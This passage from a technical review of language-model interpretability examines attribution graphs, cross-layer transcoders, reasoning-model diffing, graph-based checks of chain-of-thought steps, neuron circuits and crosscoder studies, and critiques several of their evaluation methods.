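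Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it follows "Aunt". A graph can also omit the step a researcher most wants to explain. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer, B, mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and left out how Haiku had recognised 1945 as the right year. Researchers found features that seem to mark the correct option only after further investigation. Later work has added attention to the graphs, but according to the 2025 review, nobody had yet reproduced that work on open models.

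Ameisen and colleagues describe further cases where the method fails:

- On a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms. The researchers could not trace what had triggered the model's refusal.
- A graph shows only active features, although an answer may depend on one that the model has suppressed. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that turn off when it recognises a name.
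- Features can be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

### The charge that CLTs skip steps

A CLT can also misrepresent a model's computation without leaving any error term. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other through several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work this way, the CLT is unfaithful, meaning it reproduces the model's activity by a different mechanism.

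Critics have since argued that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. They demonstrate this with a toy model that has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The model checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first MLP block computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The values g and h do the same for c and d. The second block then computes

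i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The second block depends on the results of the first, so the model takes two real steps.

A CLT could learn those steps, with one feature for each of the five values. Or it could treat every combination of inputs as a separate case. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, it could use the first-layer feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

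This is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other fifteen. It can write e and g to the output of the first block and i to the output of the second. On this input, the two solutions compare as follows:

| | Two steps | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Active features at the first layer | 2 | 1 |
| Active features at the second layer | 1 | 0 |
| Length that the penalty counts | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | √3 ≈ 1.7 |
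| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Features needed for all inputs | 5 | 12 |

The shortcut has the lower penalty because the CLT's loss penalizes the joint length of a feature's writing directions. If one feature writes N directions of equal length, the penalty is √N times that for writing one direction, while N separate features incur N times the penalty. The shortcut needs a larger dictionary, but the loss doesn't penalize inactive features.

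Trained CLTs took such a shortcut. With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, a CLT reconstructed both blocks' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. In its graph, the second block's result would appear to come straight from the inputs, even though the real model breaks when the connection between the blocks is cut. A per-layer transcoder cannot take this shortcut, because its first-layer features cannot write to the second block's output, and on the toy model it learned the intermediate step.

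The shortcut above fails on some inputs outside the original set. If a = 1.5, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real model gives e = 1.5 and i = 0.5, whereas the shortcut gives i = 0. Some commenters care about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions like this one. On that view, the CLT's account may be good enough if it always predicts the right output. The critics reply that two methods can always give the same output and still work differently. Multiplication can be done by repeated addition or by long multiplication, for example, and an explanation should identify which one the model uses.

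The toy model is also unusually easy to replace with a list of cases. If it compared 20 pairs instead of two, the step-by-step solution would need 41 features, but the shortcut would need over a million just for the inputs where every pair differs. Real models handle far more combinations than any CLT has features, which should force a CLT to learn some intermediate steps. In practice, the CLT graph for Haiku on the Dallas question included the intermediate step "Texas", and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, found the same step with a CLT for Gemma 2 2B.

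The evidence for skipped steps in language models is indirect. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers of a CLT supplied nearly all the direct contributions, while per-layer transcoders spread them evenly. These patterns could mean that the CLTs skip steps, or they could arise because a CLT is supposed to record a persistent feature only once, at the layer where it first appears, which also shifts activity toward early layers. Not all CLTs show this shift. The review by Lindsey and colleagues reports CLTs whose use of features generally increased with depth before dropping in the last few layers.

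Per-layer transcoders and a CLT gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the MIT licence, a standard software licence that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer graph, the model appeared to combine a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs with features for words about selling. The CLT graph looked like pure memorisation, with early features for the exact tokens leading almost directly to the answer. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The verb features therefore influence the output, but the critics found no counterpart to them in the CLT. This may be a single missed feature rather than a sign of a general bias. Researchers also don't know the true mechanism, so they can't rule out that the per-layer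 graph is the misleading one.

A more decisive test would block what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the two layers build a feature in parallel, and fail if the second layer depends on the first layer's result. Researchers could also change the CLT by limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write, or by penalizing it separately for each layer it writes to. One person who tried separate penalties on CLTs for Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

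### A test on a known circuit

Researchers can also check a CLT by applying it where they already know part of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete the date with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues had already studied this behaviour with a transcoder for a single MLP block, at layer 10. A handful of its features recovered most of the model's performance, and in circuits of fewer than 24 units, features worked better than neurons. The features responded to starting years in a certain range and promoted the years that followed. Even the full transcoder did not quite match the original block.

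Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the test with a CLT for all 12 layers. The CLT had 589,824 features, about 79 of them active per token, and matched GPT-2's predicted token 59% of the time. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest links to the ten most likely answers. They then measured how those features affected the scores of all possible years as the starting year changed.

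The result only partly matched the known mechanism. Several influential features promoted large numbers, and texts that activated them often contained rising sequences of dates or prices. But the feature with the strongest link to the answer "18" promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90, so by itself it does not compare two numbers. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which is more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. One fairly influential feature even promoted small numbers.

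Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of a contrast such as "pros and cons", which suggests that it represents opposites in general. The feature had no clear counterpart in the earlier study.

The CLT thus found relevant features without the targeted experiments of the original study, but it did not find the same clean comparison. Choosing features from one prompt may explain part of the difference, since the earlier study combined results from many prompts. The analysis also measures each feature's direct effect on the output separately, so it could miss a comparison that depends on several features together.

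### Open tools

Researchers outside the large AI companies can now trace such circuits. The circuit-tracer library computes attribution graphs, displays them and runs interventions on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It comes with per-layer transcoders for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and with CLTs for two small models, but it doesn't train transcoders. With attention and rescaling frozen, it computes links exactly, whereas the method of Marks and colleagues estimates them from slopes. People can also use it without programming through the website Neuronpedia, where they had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 review.

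Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide software for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, on 300 million tokens, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Storing the activations for such a run would normally take about 20 terabytes. The library compresses them to about 4 terabytes, but the rounding this involves adds an error of 12.5% to the stored activations. It passes finished CLTs to circuit-tracer, which computes the attribution graphs.

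Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores can't detect skipped steps. The shortcut in the toy model leaves no error term, so it would get a perfect score on both. Comparing a CLT graph with one from per-layer transcoders is a better check, and circuit-tracer supports both types of transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. If an intermediate step appears in only one of the two graphs, researchers can test it by changing the corresponding features in the model.

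## What traced circuits show about reasoning, and how far they hold

An attribution graph explains why a model favoured one next token on one prompt, but a chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens. In the 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Researchers who apply circuit tracing to reasoning have therefore asked narrower questions, such as what reasoning training changed in a model, or whether the graphs of correct and incorrect steps differ.

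### Modelling only what reasoning training changed

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with their base models. The main comparison is between R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model that was fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 to produce it. A transcoder adapter reproduces only the change that fine-tuning made to an MLP block's output, whereas an ordinary transcoder reproduces the whole output. If the base model's block outputs (2, 1) for some input and the reasoning model's block outputs (2, 3), the adapter only has to output (0, 2).

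At each layer, the researchers keep the reasoning model's attention, put back the base model's MLP, and run an adapter T beside it:

u = h + Attention(h)

h′ = u + MLP_base(u) + T(u)

T has the form of an ordinary transcoder, with 8,192 features at each of the 28 layers, and is the only part trained. The researchers train it to match the reasoning model's predictions and its state at every layer, with a penalty for feature activity. They also pass states from the adapted model through the remaining layers of the reasoning model, and vice versa, and penalise differences in the predictions. When they left out this step, the states still matched closely, but mixing layers from the two models damaged the predictions more.

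The table shows how often each version's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's, on text that the reasoning model had written.

| Version | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs ("hybrid") | 28.5% |
| Hybrid plus adapter, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| Hybrid plus adapter, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
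| Hybrid with its MLPs retrained in full | 8.5% |

Dictionaries that reproduce a model's whole activity typically need 20 to 200 active features per token. The densest adapter comes close to full retraining, so sparsity accounts for little of the remaining error. Hu and colleagues attribute much of that error to their training text, which came from a different reasoning model, QwQ-32B. When they adapted a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, to match QwQ-32B itself, the text came from the right model, and the adapted model nearly equalled QwQ-32B's benchmark accuracy.

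This accuracy comes partly from leaving most of the model unexplained. The base model's MLPs remain ordinary MLPs, and the adapter doesn't describe how training changed attention. The hybrid has the new attention but writes short answers and scores poorly, so the attention changes alone don't produce the reasoning behaviour. They may still be necessary, because every adapted model includes them.

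### The features behind "wait"

Hu and colleagues examined the 7B pair more closely using an adapter with 1.4 active features per token. They used GPT-5-mini to sort the adapter's features by the text that activated them and the tokens they promoted. About 48% concerned general language, 37% concerned technical content such as mathematics and code, and only 9% concerned behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as hedging and backtracking.

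The researchers then added each class of features to a minimal adapter, or removed it from the full one, and had the model write full answers to four benchmarks: AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The table shows the average change in accuracy (percentage points) and answer length (tokens).

| Class | Accuracy when added | Length when added | Accuracy when removed | Length when removed |
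|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behaviour | +3.1 | +2,729 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical content | +1.3 | +283 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | +2.0 | +898 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the technical and language features affect accuracy disproportionately, which is true relative to their effect on length. In absolute terms, the reasoning features had the largest effect on both accuracy and length, although the differences in accuracy are small.

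The minimal adapter contained only "template" features, which respond to the formatting tokens around the user's question. It raised average accuracy from the hybrid's 29.4% to 46.5%, while answers grew only from 1,237 to 1,504 tokens. The full adapter reached 55.2% with 7,216 tokens. About two-thirds of the full adapter's accuracy gain came with little extra written reasoning. Some of that gain probably reflects more coherent text, since 32% of the hybrid's answers broke down into repetition.

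To study hesitation, the researchers built an attribution graph for one point in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solution to an AIME problem. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly concluded that the sum of two number bases was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". Adapter features that directly promote hesitation words made the strongest contributions to this prediction. These features received input from template features and, through the base model's weights, from the embeddings of earlier tokens. Earlier hesitation words also contributed.

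The graph had no meaningful link from the answer, "70", and no adapter feature for checking it or expressing doubt. Hu and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning changes trigger "Wait" by reflex, without checking the answer themselves. The base model's MLPs might still do some checking that the graph can't show, because the adapter doesn't break them into features.

A graph explains only a single "Wait", so the researchers also tested the explanation on whole answers. They selected 4,812 features that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", along with 811 template features. The two groups together make up about 2.5% of the adapter.

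| Version | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without both groups | 0.5 |
| Hybrid plus template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both groups | 5.5 |

The fall in "wait" is partly expected, because the researchers chose many of these features for promoting that word, so the effect on length is more informative. Removing both groups shortened answers by more than half but left accuracy unchanged on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Changing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects on hesitation and length. When the researchers suppressed the selected features in the reasoning model itself, answers again became shorter, but accuracy fell somewhat more.

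The experiment shows that a small set of features controls how often this model hesitates and how much it writes. It doesn't show how the model solves the problems, and the nearly unchanged scores suggest that much of its ability to solve them lies outside these features.

### Checking reasoning steps by their graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the graph of a mistaken step looks different from that of a correct one, which doesn't require interpreting each feature. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and built one graph for each step of a chain of thought, tracing back from the model's output scores.

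They pruned each graph, keeping about 80% of the influence, and summarised it in a fixed list of numbers. These include the number of active features and their distribution over the layers, the averages and extremes of their activations and influence, measures of how densely the graph is connected, and the probability and uncertainty of the predicted token. A classifier built from decision trees then used the list to predict whether the step was correct.

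The researchers used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. A program labelled the steps in the logical and arithmetic problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, labelled the GSM8K steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of those labels by hand. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance. The probe is a small neural network trained on the step's average hidden state, and the best baseline is the strongest of ten simpler methods, including the probe.

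| Task | Probe | Best baseline | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.536 | 0.588 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 0.544 | 0.765 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 0.560 | 0.626 | 0.702 |

The graph classifier was the most accurate on all three tasks, and on arithmetic it stayed ahead for expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators. But the probe was barely more accurate than chance, and one that read particular tokens or combined several layers might do better. So the results don't show that researchers need a graph to get this information.

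Most of the signal doesn't seem to come from the graph's shape either. How strongly features were active and how much they influenced the output mattered more than how they were connected. On arithmetic, AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.909 without the measures of connectivity, to 0.896 without the overall statistics, and to 0.883 without the statistics on activation and influence.

The method is also far from a practical checker. To catch 95% of the mistakes, it would wrongly flag 37% of correct arithmetic steps, 80% of correct GSM8K steps, and about 79% of correct steps on the logic problems, where only 0.2% of steps were wrong. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument, since building the graphs takes too much compute for routine use.

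To see whether mistakes look alike across tasks, they trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others:

| Trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Among the classifiers tested on a new task, only the one trained on arithmetic and tested on logic beat the new task's best baseline, and two of the scores were below chance. Training on all three tasks worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error, but this doesn't show that all errors share one pattern.

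The graphs also helped the researchers repair individual mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the remaining 7. In the graph for that step, a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When the researchers set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by amplifying a feature that had been too weak.

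A last-layer feature acts directly on the scores of possible next tokens. Suppressing it made the model less likely to write a multiplication, and the model then computed the rest of the solution as usual. The repair shows a cause of the wrong choice at that point, but not how the model normally decides the order of operations. Two selected cases also don't show how often such repairs would work.

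### Whether one circuit describes a whole task

A circuit traced from a single example may include details that matter only for that example. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose two further tests. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of its parts recur across examples of a task. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

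The researchers tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, logical expressions, two tasks that require finding information in the prompt, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit included every part kept for at least half of the examples.

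"Reuse" is the average share of the parts in each example's circuit that also belong to the task's circuit. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, median reuse was 89% with one method of estimating contributions and 78% with another. When the parts were single MLP neurons, it was about 4% with either method.

The results reversed for specificity, with neuron circuits more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and blocks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the method. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Whole MLP blocks appear in circuits across tasks because every task depends on them, so finding the same block in two circuits doesn't show that the tasks share a reasoning procedure.

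Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from Gemma Scope SAEs, one on the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers. They kept the error terms fixed when they removed features. The table shows averages over the six tasks, with the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% (range) | −0.2% |
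| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

SAE features therefore did not resolve the conflict. Most of their advantage in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for SAE features and 4% for neurons. On logic and the science questions, reuse of SAE features was only 2% to 5%. SAEs with four times as many features did not raise reuse on the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

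A shared circuit can miss features that affect the answer. In one of the tasks, the model has to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the correct name. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

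Reuse can be low even if the model follows the same procedure each time. A question about Dallas should activate a Texas feature, and one about Oakland a California feature. The model may find both state capitals the same way, but the test counts the two features as different parts. To detect a common procedure, researchers would have to match features by their role, such as representing the state that links a city to the capital.

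The circuit found also depends on the method of estimating contributions. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. For circuits of heads and blocks, the two methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the first method alone produced circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. A claim that two tasks share a circuit can therefore depend more on the method than on the tasks.

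*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for such controls. Feature attribution, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Li and Subramani tested one alternative by also removing random sets of parts, each set the same size as the circuit. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set, so those circuits were not arbitrary, even where they lacked consistency or specificity.

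None of the six tasks requires a written chain of thought or several generated steps, so the study does not test whether the circuits for a long solution would be more or less consistent. They could be more consistent because procedures such as checking recur, or less consistent because the content keeps changing.

### Circuits made of neurons

The low reuse of SAE features raises the question of whether circuit tracing needs a learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues, who traced the Dallas question through neurons, also compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, using the subject-verb agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues. They allowed the SAE circuits to include error terms.

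Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons, and these coordinates mix the actual neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons themselves, which, unlike the output coordinates, each pass separately through the MLP's nonlinear function. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The researchers closed the remaining gap with a better estimate of each neuron's contribution. The estimate holds attention patterns and rescaling fixed, as an attribution graph does, and also treats each neuron's nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier. With this estimate, they found a circuit of about 200 neurons that preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when they set the other neurons to their average values. Removing those 200 neurons eliminated nearly all of the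 preference.

Because neurons are part of the original model, circuits built from them have no error term and can't skip a step the way a cross-layer transcoder can. But the agreement task tests only the choice between two verb forms, and the Dallas example, though it includes an intermediate result, still ends in a single answer. Neither shows that neuron circuits can explain a chain of thought.

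Neuron circuits are also large. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily. In Li and Subramani's test on Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit had 2,242 neurons but only 226 SAE features, and removing either set had a similar effect on accuracy. This suggests that SAE features can give a shorter description, although the comparison isn't entirely even. Removing a feature from the residual stream can remove contributions from several earlier layers, while removing a neuron affects only its own output. inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token, so the neuron description may become longer as models grow.

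Better descriptions of neurons could make long circuits easier to use. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The test covers what individual neurons respond to, so it doesn't show whether a series of neurons carries out a reasoning step.

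In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic also returned to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

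They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. The crosscoder result showed that a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, but if the layers largely share a common code, researchers may be able to follow some information through a model without learning a separate direction for each layer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. Recalling a fact is one step in answering a two-hop question, so this result supports using neurons to trace such steps but does not cover a sequence of them.

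A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models. For detecting harmful text, they usually worked less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Training therefore still helps with some tasks, even if individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

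### Decomposing the weights

SAEs, transcoders and neurons all describe a model's activity. Another approach divides up the weights that produce it. Suppose a matrix maps the direction for Texas to the one for Austin, and the direction for France to the one for Paris. If t, a, f and p are these four directions as column vectors, the matrix could be

W = a tᵀ + p fᵀ

If the Texas and France directions are at right angles, only the first part is needed on a text about Texas, and removing the second would change nothing. Each part is an operation with an input and an output, whereas an SAE feature for Texas doesn't specify what the model does with that information.

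*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding such parts. The method looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. A component can include weights from several layers, so it could represent an operation that two layers carry out jointly. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including one whose representations were spread across layers. This directly tests the cross-layer problem, but the toy models were not solving anything like a written mathematics problem.

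Requiring the parts to add up to the original weights rules out a replacement network that reproduces the output with entirely different weights. But many sets of parts can have the same sum, and the method relies on a preference for simple, rarely needed parts to select the right set. Weight decomposition therefore also depends on assumptions about what a mechanism looks like.

The Anthropic team that developed attribution graphs no longer focuses mainly on full decomposition. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year toward work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. The team is therefore working on ways to monitor internal activations directly, which may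 not require first tracing every step that produced them.

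## Carrying reasoning features from one task to another

A monitor or steering method based on a reasoning feature is much more useful if the feature works on tasks other than the one where researchers found it. A claim that a reasoning feature carries over can mean that it is active in several tasks, that it affects the answers in several tasks, or that researchers can take it from one task or model and use it to improve performance on another.

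An active feature may not affect the answer, and a feature that does affect it can't necessarily be used to improve it. For example, removing a feature that keeps text grammatical could lower scores on many tasks, but amplifying it wouldn't make the model reason better.

### Features shared between tasks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (July 2026) measured how many features four tasks share. In each task, Gemma 2 2B had to follow a pattern set by its prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain words, applying rules about invented categories, or translating a word. The researchers used three types of SAE at layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. For each task, they kept the features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of examples and across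 nearly all versions of the prompt. This left between 4 and 78 features.

The highest overlap, as a share of all features in either set, was 0.40 for TopK SAEs, 0.36 for Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of different sizes) and 0.13 for ReLU SAEs. These sets were small. The TopK sets for copying and labelling, which had an overlap of 0.40, contained five and nine features and shared four. None of the features from the four tasks appeared in the sets that the researchers selected, by a different method, for recalling which country a city is in.

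A feature that is active on almost any text would also pass this filter, so the researchers removed each task's set and compared the effect with that of removing 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. Removing the nine TopK features for labelling cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected features had a larger effect than removing the random ones. But the researchers removed each task's whole set, so the result doesn't show how much the shared features contributed.

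Hoang and colleagues also removed features one at a time and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They could classify the pattern of changes for 80 of the 239 selected features. Only three of these consistently pushed the output in one direction, and 74 had diffuse effects. Diffuse effects make sense for a feature involved in copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise the scores of different tokens. A feature can therefore have the same function in two tasks without affecting the output in the same way.

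*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) found less sharing between tasks. The researchers gave Gemma 1 2B prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and averaged the model's activations at the arrows over many prompts to get a "task vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. They then broke these vectors into SAE features and steered with each feature on every task. Most features helped with exactly one task, but those for related tasks, such as translation, often helped with others in the same group.

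### Comparing models with a crosscoder

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a small set of features controls how well reasoning training on mathematics carries over to other subjects. The paper is by a different group from the one behind RouteSAE.

Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B were each trained in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a stronger model's full solutions. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward that depended only on its final answer. Reinforcement learning gave better results than fine-tuning on all five question sets outside mathematics, but the change from the base model varied. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B rose from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but only from 31.7% to 32.7% on the medical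 questions of HeadQA. Qwen2.5-7B fell slightly on CommonsenseQA, from 77.6% to 76.1%.

To compare the models' features, the researchers trained a crosscoder that spans models instead of layers. It reads the middle layer of the base, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models, and each feature has a separate writing direction for each model. The relative lengths of these directions indicate how specific a feature is to one model. If the lengths are 1, 1 and 2, the third model's share of the feature is half.

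The models shared most of their features. Fine-tuning produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, and most of these appeared early in training. Reinforcement learning produced fewer such features, and the most specific ones kept changing until late in training.

Such counts can mislead because a crosscoder may represent one shared concept as separate features for each model, a problem called latent decoupling. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) tested a design that chooses active features separately for each model. That design produced more features that seemed specific to the chat model, but decoupling affected them more. Some of the model-specific features that Shi and colleagues counted may also result from decoupling, although that wouldn't necessarily explain why fine-tuning produced more of them.

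*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* also uses a two-model crosscoder, to study the word "wait". The features that most lowered the probability of "wait" included more that were specific to the reasoning model than the features that most raised it. Many corresponded to restarting or concluding a line of thought. Steering with some of them made the model give its final answer, and steering in the opposite direction made it continue reasoning.

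### How Shi and colleagues chose their features

For each of the five question sets, Shi and colleagues used only the questions that the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly and the base model answered incorrectly. They computed every feature's activation in both models at the last token of each question and averaged the difference across questions. They kept features whose average difference exceeded 20% of the highest average difference for that question set. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features passed on all five sets, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 did.

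This procedure doesn't show that the features are linked to success, because reinforcement learning may strengthen a feature on every question, including those that both models get right or both get wrong. Such a feature would still pass on all five sets, and the researchers did not compare the selected questions with the others.

The scores also depend on the crosscoder's encoder weights for each model. The researchers computed each model's activations using only that model's part of the encoder. If both models contained a direction at strength 1, but the encoder multiplied it by 2 for one model and by 1 for the other, the feature would appear to differ by 1 even though the models' states were the same.

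The researchers next set the selected features to zero in the reinforcement-trained model and to a fixed high value of 3 in the base model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions selected in the same way. The researchers did not use LogiQA, which covers logic, or PIQA, which covers physical common sense, to choose the features.

| Question set | Qwen3-4B, removed | Qwen3-4B, amplified | Qwen2.5-7B, removed | Qwen2.5-7B, amplified |
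|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

### Why these scores could only move one way

Before the intervention, the reinforcement-trained model answered all of these questions correctly and the base model answered all of them incorrectly, so no intervention could have raised the reinforcement-trained model's score or lowered the base model's.

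The problem is clearest in PIQA, where each question has two options, so a model that changes a wrong answer must choose the right one. The 28.2-point gain therefore shows only that amplification changed 28.2% of the answers.

OpenBookQA has four options. If amplification made the base model switch to one of the other three at random, a third of the switches would give the right answer. The gain of 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B would then require 37.5% of its answers to change. Random switching can't explain the gain of 55.6 points on SciQ, which also has four options, because it would add at most 33.3 points even if every answer changed. But disturbing a model doesn't change its answers at random. If the right answer was often the base model's second choice, a small change to its activations in almost any direction could produce it.

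The selected questions probably include many such close calls, because two versions of the same model will disagree on some questions by chance. Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer CommonsenseQA questions correctly after reinforcement learning, but the researchers still treated the questions it newly got right as examples of generalisation.

Testing only these questions also hides any harm to performance on other questions. Suppose the base model answers 869 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and 60 of the questions it gets wrong belong to the selected group. Fixing 55.6% of those 60 would add about 33 correct answers, but getting 4% of the 869 wrong would cancel that gain.

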